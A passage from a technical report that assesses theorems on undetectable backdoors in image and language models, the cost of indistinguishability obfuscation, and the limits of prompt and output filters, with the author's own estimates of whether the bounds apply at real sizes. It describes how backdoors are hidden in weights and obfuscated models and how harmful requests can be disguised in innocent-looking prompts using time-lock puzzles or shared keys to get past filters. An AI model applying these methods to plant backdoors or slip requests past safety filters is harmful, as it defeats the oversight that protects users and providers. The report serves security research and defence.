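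Trained weights follow no known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues had to choose a reference model to compare with the backdoored one. They chose the original with only the noise added. If the original model's decisions are clear enough, the noise changes none of them, and the reference model is as clean as the original. They prove that telling the backdoored model from the reference model is at least as hard as sparse PCA, even for an auditor who reads all the weights.

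The security parameter in this theorem is the width of the layers, and the auditor's advantage tends to zero at an unspecified rate, so we cannot yet compute the bound for any real network. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18, one of the paper's test networks, receives 512 numbers. Much of the evidence that sparse PCA is hard rests on the planted clique problem. On 512 points, planted clique takes only about 2^40 steps by the leading term of the quasi-polynomial attack, which an AI chip can do in a fraction of a second (own arithmetic). Planted clique therefore gives no reason to think sparse PCA is hard at width 512, though this calculation does not provide an attack on sparse PCA itself.

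Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures (a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ViT-Small) on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 per cent of images. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. Fine-tuning did not reliably weaken the backdoor, though it did in some cases.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so an ordinary accuracy test may reveal the backdoor at the widths used in the experiments. If the noise changes no decisions, the reference model is as accurate as the original, and an auditor who knows that accuracy can measure it again and compare. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 90 per cent, the standard error is 0.3 points, so even the smallest drop is five standard errors (own arithmetic). This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns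 widths that grow without limit.

Eggen and colleagues object to the reference model because normal training doesn't produce weights with that noise added. An auditor who can download the original would see at once that someone had changed the weights. The theorem shows only that the auditor could not tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor, and a cautious auditor would reject the model either way.

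Their own attack avoids the noise. Any network that separates two classes must have directions in its internal activations that lead from one class to the other. The attacker finds such a direction with a simple classifier, keeps only its largest components, and strengthens the network's response along it. The attacker does this in an extra layer before the output, then merges that layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks unchanged. An optimised trigger pushes images of one chosen class along the direction until the model assigns them to another.

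Eggen and colleagues tried this on ResNet18 and a vision transformer, using everyday photographs and medical images. They report consistently high success and a negligible loss of accuracy. None of the five defences they tested removed the backdoor without ruining the model. Their argument for undetectability assumes that the auditor has no clean model to compare with, and so must decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice. They borrow the spike in variance from the 2022 ReLU network, but acknowledge that the original argument does not carry over exactly because trained weights are not independent. Without a reduction to a problem of known size, we cannot estimate how much computation an attack would take or assign a value to ε.

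## Run-time backdoor detection and theorems that rest on program obfuscation

An auditor who cannot find a backdoor in the weights may still catch it in use, because the attacker has to send the model an input that triggers it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied when a defender can recognise that input as it arrives. They framed the problem as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs.

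1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from some class, such as all networks of a given architecture.
2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

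The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from the distribution and see the function's outputs on them. The attacker knows the defender's method. Christiano and colleagues call a class defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger must be chosen at random, and only after the attacker has committed to f. Consider the class of functions that accept exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* first, it could choose an f that accepts only x* and an f* that accepts only some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that accepts one random input, along with a random input that the function rejects, and could only guess which function it had.

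This rule excludes some of the backdoors described earlier. The game does not cover the signature backdoor, because a loan application with a hidden digital signature is not a random draw from ordinary applications. It covers an attacker who needs the model to misbehave on an ordinary input that the attacker did not choose.

### How rare the trigger must be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For example, the class of rules that approve every bank applicant whose income exceeds some threshold has VC dimension 1. These rules can approve or reject any single applicant, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer.

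Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

as the VC dimension grows. The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. Once VC · ε is around 1, the defender may be unable to do better than toss a coin.

The attack behind this limit uses a set of inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, and a distribution that produces only those inputs. The attacker picks f at random from functions that together produce every pattern, then changes its answer on the trigger alone to get f*. Since every pattern was equally likely for f, f* looks just as random as f.

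The defence predicts what the model should answer on an input and compares that with its actual answer. A 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes a function's answers on m − 1 random inputs and predicts its answer on the next one, with an error rate of at most VC/m. The defender runs the algorithm on many independent samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the model. Each sample must be large enough for a good prediction, but small enough that it probably contains no input on which f* differs from f.

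For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly in proportion to W · L · log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. A network with 10^9 weights and 32 layers has a VC dimension near 10^12, so the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in 10^12 (my own arithmetic, with hidden constants set to one). But this estimate assumes weights with unlimited precision. If each weight is a 16-bit number, there are at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10) different networks, so the VC dimension is at most 1.6 × 10^10.

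Even with the smaller figure, the defence is impossible to run in practice. The proof bounds the false-alarm rate by 2 · VC/m, so limiting false alarms to 1 per cent of clean inputs requires 3.2 trillion inputs per sample. If the backdoor affects one input in 13 trillion, about a quarter of the samples will contain an affected input, which a majority vote can tolerate. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would receive such an input by chance about once in 35 years. Just running the model on one sample would occupy an AI chip for 74 days, even if each input were a single token (own arithmetic). The prediction algorithm would then have to work out every pattern of answers the networks could give on those 3.2 trillion inputs, which no computer could do.

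For a backdoor that affects one input in a million, VC · ε is 16,000 and the guarantee is vacuous. A defender might still catch the backdoor, because the matching attack needs inputs on which the network could give any pattern of answers, and ordinary prompts are probably not like that.

### Defenders with limited time

Christiano and colleagues also study defenders who must run in polynomial time. They compare defence with PAC learning, in which an efficient algorithm must use random labelled examples to find, with high probability, a rule that is wrong on few inputs. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but the reverse does not hold, so defending can be easier than learning.

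Their natural example is decision trees, when every string of input bits is equally likely. The defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once. A short argument (own derivation) shows how this is possible. A leaf at depth k, reached after k yes-or-no tests, receives a fraction 2^-k of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth k in the clean tree and a leaf at depth k* in the altered tree. The two trees then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least a fraction 2^-(k+k*) of all inputs. This fraction cannot exceed ε, so k + k* is at least log₂(1/ε).

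In a tree with 1,024 leaves, fewer than 1 per cent of random inputs reach depth 17 or more. If ε is at most 2^-33, or one input in 8.6 billion, a trigger that reaches depth 16 or less in the clean tree must reach depth 17 or more in the altered one. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches depth 17 or more, and will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time whether the tree is clean or altered.

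This defender learns nothing about the correct answers and looks only at how the tree reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues discuss whether such "mechanistic" defences might work more widely, but a neural network has no obvious counterpart to the depth of a leaf.

However, if a certain kind of program obfuscation exists, no efficient method can work for every program. A program obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works. Vitalik Buterin (2026) recounts in *Obfuscation* that a 2001 result showed perfect obfuscation, which reveals nothing beyond the outputs, to be impossible in general. Cryptographers settled for a weaker form called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If two programs of equal size compute the same function, iO guarantees that no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

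Christiano and colleagues combine iO with a puncturable pseudorandom function. The outputs of a pseudorandom function look random to anyone without its secret key. If the function is puncturable, whoever holds the secret key can make a reduced key that works on every input except x* and reveals nothing about the output there.

The clean function f is an obfuscated program containing the full key, and it outputs one pseudorandom bit. Once chance has picked the trigger, the attacker builds f*, an obfuscated program that contains the reduced key and, for x*, the opposite of the correct bit. We can get from one to the other by changes that the defender cannot notice:

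- Replace the full key in f with the reduced key and the correct bit for x*. The program still computes the same function, so iO hides the change.
- Replace the correct bit with a coin toss. Without the full key, the correct bit already looks like one.
- Replace the coin toss with the opposite of the correct bit, which also looks like a coin toss.

The defender's advantage is therefore at most the advantage against iO plus twice the advantage against the pseudorandom function (own arithmetic). This reduction is tight, so any serious loss must come from the security proof of iO. The two functions differ on only one of the 2^n possible n-bit inputs, so a defender with unlimited computing time would win easily.

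The theorem is about circuits, which are programs made of simple logic gates. A network with weights of fixed precision can be written as a circuit, so no efficient defence works for every network someone could write down. But the function in the proof outputs pseudorandom bits, and nobody would train a classifier to do that. A defender only needs a method that works for the networks people train, and the theorem does not rule out such a method.

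### Backdoors in obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) uses iO to hide a backdoor in useful models. The example is again a bank that buys a loan model, but now the bank can read the weights. The theorem covers every training procedure, provided the seller obfuscates the model before releasing it. In this process, called the honest obfuscated pipeline, the seller trains a network, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

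A dishonest seller adds a secret check before the obfuscation step. If iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient auditor can tell the result from an honestly obfuscated model, even with white-box access. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing inputs that trigger it does not help others create new ones. The earlier white-box backdoor for random Fourier features was less general and lacked this property.

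iO does not give this result directly, because the clean and backdoored models compute different functions. Cryptographers usually bridge such a gap with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches 128 bits to 256. Picture a clean model with an extra check that applies G to part of the input and compares the result with a fixed random string r. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings are outputs of G, so the check can almost certainly never succeed. The model still computes the same function, and iO hides the check. Now replace r with G(s) for a secret s. No efficient auditor can tell G(s) from a random string, but a seller who knows s can pass the check. Requiring a valid signature as well prevents a customer who learns s from using it on a new application.

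The honest model must be obfuscated too, because iO only makes obfuscated programs look alike. If honest sellers released their weights as trained, an obfuscated model would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues give reasons why an honest seller might obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets or stopping people from extracting training data. They think a result this strong is unlikely to hold for arbitrary training without obfuscation.

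For image classifiers and other models with numerical inputs, the secret can go into the least significant digits of the input, which barely changes it. Prompts are made of words and have no such digits, so Kalavasis and colleagues hide the secret in the wording of an ordinary-looking text. This part of their work assumes that a suitable steganographic function, which hides messages in this way, is available.

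The second of the seven steps requires the system in the proof to be the system in use. Developers of open-weight models publish ordinary, unobfuscated weights, so the theorem does not apply to them. A bank can also insist on receiving the weights as trained. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and iO requires too much computation for them to be practical.

### What obfuscation costs

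In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed iO from assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2020), where Lin is a professor, the four assumptions concern elliptic-curve groups with a pairing, LWE, a related problem with noisy linear equations over large fields, and a very simple pseudorandom generator. The proof needs each to be subexponentially hard to break, meaning that attacks take at least 2^(λ^c) steps for some fixed c > 0.

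Vitalik, a co-founder of Ethereum, puts the running time of such schemes "somewhere over" λ^10, with λ at 100 or 120. At λ = 100 that is 10^20 operations, which an AI chip could perform in 28 hours (own arithmetic). But Vitalik says in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. The estimates differ because λ^10 leaves out the size of the program, the number of input bits and the constants.

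A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 2^47 logic gates per token at the rates used earlier. The table shows how long an AI chip would need to produce one token with various overheads per gate. I calculated these times assuming 10^15 operations a second, λ = 128 and hidden constants of one.

| Overhead per gate | Operations per token | Time on one AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 × 10^14 | 0.14 seconds |
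| log₂ of the number of gates | 6.6 × 10^15 | 7 seconds |
| The same, times λ | 8.5 × 10^17 | 14 minutes |
| The same, times λ^3 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 160 days |
| λ^10 | 1.7 × 10^35 | 5 trillion years |

The second row is the ideal case of quasilinear overhead, in which the obfuscated program is larger than the original by little more than a logarithmic factor. Shi, Ma and Dai aim for this growth rate in *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, whereas earlier provably secure constructions have a polynomial blow-up. For programs written as Turing machines with bounded inputs, cryptographers have reduced the size overhead to a factor of 2. But neither result gives a running time for a real program, because the dependence on λ can matter far more than the dependence on program size, as the lower rows show.

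Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, found the overhead of obfuscation too large even for programs much smaller than a language model. Their signature scheme needs obfuscation to be secure, but they implemented it without obfuscation because even a quasilinear construction would have added too much overhead.

The most ambitious attempt to make iO faster is *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025, last revised in June 2026). It starts from functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one function of the encrypted data and nothing else. The usual way to build iO from functional encryption is to run the encryption algorithm for each input bit inside the decryption for the previous bit. *Diamond iO* replaces this recursion with a chain of matrix products. The evaluator has two matrices for each input bit, one for 0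 and one for 1, and multiplies together the ones that match the input.

Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the conversion step at least 2^118 times faster, and that the step now takes less than 10^-31 per cent of the total evaluation time. If the conversion took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 quadrillion years. If the true figures are close to these bounds and describe the same setting, the old conversion took about 330 times as long as the entire evaluation does now, so the whole process would be only a few hundred times faster than before (own arithmetic). Decryption accounts for practically all the remaining time.

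In July 2026, Vitalik described Diamond iO's running time as "planetary" instead of "galactic". He considered it still infeasible, but perhaps only a few optimisations away from some uses. The estimates by Suegami and colleagues suggest those optimisations would have to be very large.

Working code exists only for tiny inputs. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has implemented parts of the scheme. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, in the podcast newsletter Zero Knowledge, reports that obfuscating a circuit with 4 input bits takes more than six hours and produces a 50-gigabyte file. A function with 4 input bits and one output bit has only 16 possible inputs, so a complete table of its answers fits into two bytes, and publishing that table would reveal nothing about the program beyond those answers.

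The code also did less than a full obfuscator would. According to Suegami's *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*, it encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, supported only linear operations on encrypted data, and used a pseudorandom function that the team could not prove secure. Suegami added that the parameters might be too optimistic. The step that feeds in the input bits did match the theory.

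PSE, the Ethereum Foundation research group that runs the *Machina iO* project, set a target in the roadmap on the project's page of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. A table of answers for 64 bits would take 2 million terabytes, so this would be the first size at which obfuscation achieves something a table cannot. In a preview version of the roadmap, an estimate of the hardware and performance would have been enough, without a demonstration. A prompt of 100,000 tokens, at 17 bits each, has about 27,000 times as many input bits as the target (own arithmetic).

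Faster schemes also rest on weaker evidence. Diamond iO needs two assumptions beyond LWE, private-coin evasive LWE and all-product LWE, and the second is new. To obfuscate general programs, it also needs an idealised model of a hash function. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, note that every lattice-based iO scheme proposed so far needs some new and non-standard assumption, and that researchers have broken many of these assumptions. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, point out that a quantum attacker can break the constructions from better-studied assumptions.

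### The loss that grows with the input

Even if obfuscation were fast, the security proof of every known general-purpose construction would still have a reduction loss exponential in the number of input bits. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, Jain and Jin explain why cryptographers suspect this loss may be unavoidable.

A security proof for iO turns any attacker who can tell two obfuscated programs apart into an algorithm for a hard problem. But iO's guarantee covers only programs that compute the same function. Suppose an attacker picks two programs that differ on a single input x*, then runs the obfuscated program on x* to see which one was obfuscated. If the reduction worked with this attacker, it would solve the hard problem in polynomial time without a real attack on iO. The reduction therefore seems to need a way to check that the programs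 agree on every input. All general constructions do this, in effect, by going through the inputs one at a time, and there are 2^n of them for n input bits. Jain and Jin stress that the argument is informal and does not prove that this exponential loss is necessary.

For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, n is 1.7 million and the loss is a factor of 2^1,700,000. The table shows the value of λ needed to leave 128 bits of security after this loss. The middle column assumes that attacks on the underlying problem take 2^λ steps. The last column assumes 2^√λ steps, which also counts as subexponential hardness. I calculated these figures myself, with hidden constants set to one.

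| Input | Input bits | λ needed at 2^λ | λ needed at 2^√λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina's target | 64 | 192 | 37,000 |
| Loan application, 200 characters | 1,600 | 1,728 | 3 million |
| Grey image, 28 × 28 pixels | 6,272 | 6,400 | 41 million |
| Prompt, 100,000 tokens | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 3 × 10^12 |

In the bottom right corner, λ is about 40 times the parameter count of a 70-billion-parameter model. With an overhead of λ^10, each gate would take about 10^125 operations. The more favourable assumption reduces this to about 10^62, which still rules out any obfuscated model with a proven guarantee for prompts of this length.

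A dishonest seller with a fast obfuscator could ignore the proof and use λ = 128 anyway. The bound on the auditor's advantage would then be vacuous, so the seller would get no assurance from the theorem, but the auditor would get no method from it either. Someone would still have to find an attack that benefits from longer inputs, as with loose reductions in ordinary cryptography.

The attack on run-time detection needs much less obfuscation, because its function can be small. For example, a function with 128 input bits that runs a cipher of 2^15 gates once for each bit has 2^22 gates. If attacks on the underlying problem take 2^λ steps, λ must be 256, and an overhead of λ^10 is 2^80 operations per gate. Backdooring this function, which outputs random-looking bits, would then take 2^102 operations, or about 5,000 frontier training runs (own arithmetic, hidden constants set to one).

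### Short proofs and smaller programs

Jain and Jin avoid the exponential loss for some pairs of programs. Someone who relies on iO usually knows why the two programs compute the same function and can write a short proof. Jain and Jin turn that proof into a sequence of small changes that transform one circuit into the other. Each change replaces only a few gates with equivalent ones, so it is quick to check. Their obfuscator works gate by gate and preserves the circuit's layout, so security can be proved one change at a time. The loss then depends on the length of the equivalence proof and the size of each change, but not on the number of input bits.

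This probably helps the attack on run-time detection, where one program holds the full key and the other holds the reduced key with the correct bit. Jain and Jin constructed puncturable pseudorandom functions for which a short proof shows that the reduced key gives the right output on every input except the punctured one.

For the obfuscated loan model, the answer depends on the details of the secret check. With the generator G described above, a short proof would have to show that no seed produces the random string r. Trying all 2^128 seeds would show this, but not in a short proof. The designer might choose a generator for which some strings have a certificate that no seed produces them.

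Neither case yields a number yet. Jain and Jin's theorem still assumes subexponentially secure iO for small circuits, whose size depends on λ and on the logarithm of the original program's size. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that logarithm is only 47 for a single token, which is encouraging. But the theorem gives the size of the small circuits and the strength of the assumption only as unspecified polynomials, so the bound for pairs with a short proof cannot yet be computed. For general iO at this input length, the bound is vacuous.

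Another way to reduce the loss is to obfuscate less. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose obfuscating a single general-purpose circuit once and doing the heavy computation outside it. They designed this for private contracts on Ethereum, but a seller could in principle use it for a model. The model would run under fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The obfuscated circuit would check a short proof that the computation was done correctly, then decrypt the answer.

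If the encrypted answer and the proof took up 10,000 bits, the loss would fall from 2^1,700,000 to 2^10,000. At 2^√λ, λ would have to be about 100 million instead of 3 trillion (own arithmetic). The customer would still have to run the whole model under encryption. Suegami and Bottazzi also list parts that are not yet practical, including the proof check inside the obfuscated circuit.

### Obfuscation without a reduction

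A dishonest seller needs only an obfuscator that auditors fail to break, even if no theorem proves it secure. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic methods could make their backdoor practical. The most developed candidate is local mixing, which Vitalik calls a "wild and risky bet" in *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026).

Local mixing first makes the circuit reversible, so that its outputs determine its inputs. It then alters the circuit to leak less of its structure, adds large numbers of junk gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. Nobody has reduced its security to a standard hard problem. Hash functions such as SHA also lack such a reduction, but they earned trust by surviving decades of attacks. Local mixing's designers hope to earn trust the same way, and want to use AI to fit decades' worth of attacks into a few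 years.

Similar methods have a poor record. Programmers have long scrambled software to protect it from copying, and others regularly unscramble it. Vitalik says that local mixing "sits on a graveyard of failed attempts" at hiding keys inside programs. Muraleedharan and colleagues mention a recent machine-learning attack on a heuristic method for obfuscating quantum circuits. That method also relied on dummy gates and equivalent replacements.

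With a heuristic obfuscator, the proof that the backdoor is undetectable does not establish how strong the obfuscation is. An auditor would have to judge the obfuscation as cryptographers judge a new cipher, by the best attack anyone has found and how hard people have tried to break it. The seller would also need honest companies to release models obfuscated in the same way, because until they do, an auditor can reject a model for being obfuscated.

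## Theorems on the limits of prompt and output filters

Many AI companies screen a language model's prompts and answers with a smaller model, such as Meta's Llama Guard. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no prompt filter works if it uses much less computation than the model. A revised version with experiments, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

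The theorems on prompts start with a source of innocent prompts, most of which the filter must let through. They then construct an altered model and a way to write harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. In the table, ε is an unspecified constant between 0 and 1.

| The filter's task | The model that exists | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject prompts | One that solves puzzles hidden in prompts | Those that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where the model takes t | Time-lock puzzles based on repeated squaring |
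| Reject prompts | One that shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions |
| Reject prompts | One with a public key, which the filter also knows | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption |
| Reject answers | One that hides puzzles in its answers | Those that take fewer than 2^(ελ) steps, even if they are slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles based on repeated squaring |
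| Rewrite prompts | One that shares a secret key with the attacker | All polynomial-time filters restricted to certain edits | A watermark that survives those edits |

The second row needs no assumption if the attacker sends only one prompt, because the shared key can then be as long as the hidden message. This makes the encryption unbreakable even with unlimited computing power.

### Puzzles that take a fixed number of steps

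A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard design in 1996. The puzzle maker multiplies two large primes to get n and picks a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps only the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times.

Jane Street's *really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* gives a small example of repeated squaring modulo n, with n = 11 × 23 = 253, a starting number of 2 and t = 10 squarings. The results are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help. Rivest (2019) illustrates this in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* by asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months.

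The maker has a shortcut because they know the primes. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. Anyone who knows the primes can divide that exponent by (11 − 1)(23 − 1) = 220 and use the remainder, 144, instead. Like 2^1,024, 2^144 leaves a remainder of 71 when divided by 253. With a 2,048-bit n, the reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, so the maker needs only about 2,000 squarings even if the solver needs trillions.

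To get a harmful request past the filter, the attacker encrypts it with the puzzle's solution. A language model that writes innocent prompts uses random numbers to choose its words, and the attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The resulting prompt reads like the innocent ones. The altered model recovers the numbers from the prompt's words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. On nearly all innocent prompts the decryption fails, and the altered model answers as the original would.

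### The race between the model and the filter

The filter is safe from this attack if it can solve the puzzle before the model does. A puzzle Rivest set in 1999 gives a good idea of how fast a filter could be. It had a 2,048-bit n and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot solved it in April 2019 on an ordinary Intel processor. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that this took three and a half years, while Rivest's slides give three years and three months. Those times imply about 720,000 and 780,000 squarings a second, respectively (own arithmetic).

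A second team solved it in two months with an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. According to a message on the mailing list of GMP, the arithmetic library Fabrot used, each squaring took the team 70 nanoseconds. At that speed the puzzle takes 65 days, which is consistent with the reported two months.

A language model performs sequential steps much more slowly than a processor. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second runs 10,000 layers a second. The times in the table are this report's own calculations, based on 750,000 squarings a second for the processor and, generously, one squaring per layer for the model.

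| Who solves the puzzle | Time taken | Squarings in a row | Filter on one processor core | Filter on the 2019 FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writing 500 tokens | 5 seconds | 50,000 | 0.07 seconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Model writing 100,000 tokens | 17 minutes | 10 million | 13 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Code that the model runs on one core | 1 hour | 2.7 billion | 1 hour | 3 minutes |

In the first two rows, a filter with a single processor core is 75 times faster than the model. The model does far more computation in total, but mostly in parallel, and only sequential steps help solve the puzzle. The model also has to be extremely reliable. If it got one squaring in a million wrong, it would complete 10 million without an error about once in 22,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

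The theorem measures the model by its running time t, without distinguishing total operations from sequential steps. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on Gluch's MIT lecture, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain that the puzzle's difficulty is set equal to the model's running time per token. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that could mean 10^11 operations or 100 layers, but only the number of layers limits how many squarings the model can do in a row.

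If the model can run code, it has the same kind of processor as the filter, and the puzzle works as intended because a filter without special hardware needs as long as the model to solve it. A filter limited to 1 per cent of the model's hour has 36 seconds, and even the FPGA needs three minutes. However, the theorem's filter checks only the prompt, whereas a provider can also monitor the code the model runs, and an hour of repeated squaring would be easy to notice.

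The guarantee is weaker still because the theorem establishes only that some ε exists, not its value, so the bound cannot yet be computed. For a puzzle of 10 million squarings, ε = 0.5 would rule out only filters that stop within about 3,200 steps, or 4 milliseconds on one core. With ε = 0.9, the limit would be 2 million steps, or 2.7 seconds. These figures are this report's own calculations, with hidden constants set to one.

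Future hardware is also hard to predict. Rivest said in 2019 that the resources needed for a squaring had fallen much more than he expected. Wesolowski and Williams (2020), in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring*, proved numerical lower bounds on the depth of a circuit for this operation. A simple lower bound for 2,048-bit numbers is 11 layers of two-input gates, because each layer can at most double the number of input bits that affect an output, and 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11. At 10 picoseconds per gate, a chip that reached this limit would be about 600 times faster than the FPGA (own arithmetic).

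### The cost of disguising the puzzle

So far we have assumed the model is given n, but the attacker can't put n itself in the prompt. A random number usually has a small prime factor and n has none, so the filter would detect it. The attacker instead includes a hash of n, a scrambled and slightly shortened version that looks random. Many numbers have the same hash, so the altered model has to try them all.

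A better disguise leaves the model with more candidates to check. To limit the advantage the filter gets from the hash to δ, the proof needs about 1/δ² products of two primes to share each hash, or 2,500 for an advantage of 2 per cent. Only about one 2,048-bit number in a million is a product of two primes of at most 1,024 bits, so about 2.5 billion numbers must share each hash, and the model has no quick way to recognise the products among them. Dividing by every prime below a million rules out 96 per cent of the other numbers, which still leaves about 100 million candidates (own arithmetic). The asymptotic theorem still holds, because the number of candidates is polynomial in λ.

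It does affect a real model. With 8-bit arithmetic, each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model has room for roughly 3,500 squarings at once, so the model could perform at most 3.5 × 10^10 squarings while it writes 100,000 tokens. That is 350 per candidate, which a processor core can do in half a millisecond. Solving the puzzle still takes a lot of work, but the puzzle is no longer a time lock because the filter can divide that work among many processors.

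A filter that has to screen every request cheaply still cannot afford this work. Matching the model's 3.5 × 10^10 squarings would take one core 13 hours. If a core costs 4 cents an hour and the model costs 10 dollars per million tokens, screening would cost 52 cents for a request that costs a dollar to answer. Because the harmful prompts look innocent, the filter would have to do this for all requests. A filter limited to 1 per cent of the model's cost could do only a fiftieth of the work (own arithmetic, illustrative prices), although faster chips could close much of the gap.

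### How long the prompt must be

All the prompt theorems require innocent prompts to have high entropy, meaning that they are written with enough randomness to make room for the hidden message. A prompt chosen uniformly from 1,024 possibilities has 10 bits of entropy. The theorems state the requirement only as "poly(λ)" bits, but we can count how many bits each construction has to hide.

The time-lock version hides the description of the hash, the hash of n, the starting number, a seed for the encryption and the encrypted message. With a 2,048-bit n, everything except the message takes about 10,240 bits. The table assumes that each token of an innocent prompt carries 4 bits of entropy and the two versions with keys hide a 50-character message (own arithmetic).

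| Construction | Bits to hide | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 128-bit key | 528 | 132 tokens |
| Public key on an elliptic curve | 656 | 164 tokens |
| Time lock with a 2,048-bit n | about 10,300 | about 2,600 tokens |

All of these fit in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which some models accept, but none fits in a short chat message. A provider could block the attack by limiting prompts to a few dozen tokens or to choices from a menu, though this would make the model much less useful. A longer context does not help the model solve the puzzle faster.

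The time-lock version can hide only a short message, on the order of log λ bits, because the proof's reduction loss grows exponentially with the message's length. The message is an index into a list of harmful requests that the altered model already contains. If the index is too short, innocent prompts will often point to a request by accident. With 1,000 requests, 2,500 candidates for n and one accidental match per million innocent prompts, the index needs 42 bits. With the 100 million candidates calculated above, it needs 57 (own arithmetic).

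The attacker must also imitate the innocent source very closely. If a prompt is L bits long and the attacker calculates probabilities to P binary digits, Ball and colleagues bound the difference from the innocent source by about L · 2^L · 2^-P. For a prompt of 2,600 tokens at 17 bits each, P would have to exceed 44,000. The hybrid argument used earlier for pseudorandom tokens gives a much tighter bound. Each of the L choices adds an error of at most 2^-P, so the total is at most L · 2^-P, and 56 digits keep it below 2^-40 (own derivation).

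The time lock also works only if nobody can factor n, because a filter that had the factors could use the shortcut. The guidance that accompanied the US agencies' warning of December 2026 suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded, Matishak and Martin report. It did not say that RSA was broken. A modulus of that size would lengthen the prompt to about 3,900 tokens (own arithmetic). The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later, according to Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. A provider that keeps its users' prompts could likewise open old puzzles after a breakthrough in factoring, but the model would already have answered them.

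Ball and colleagues mention time-lock puzzles based on learning with errors (LWE), which might resist quantum computers. They have not extended the theorem to these puzzles, because their proof needs puzzles that look random.

The two versions with keys avoid most of these difficulties. The model only has to decrypt a short message, which takes almost no computation, and a filter has almost no chance of guessing a 128-bit key. These theorems hold at the sizes of deployed models if the attacker controls how the model is built, in which case they closely resemble the backdoor theorems.

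### Filters on answers and filters that rewrite prompts

A provider can also screen the model's answers. In the theorem about output filters, the altered model hides a puzzle in an answer that looks like one from the original model. The theorem also defines a measure of harm, which is computed by solving the puzzle and rating the answer by what is inside. Ball and colleagues suggest viewing this measure as the world, where the harm appears only after someone acts on the answer.

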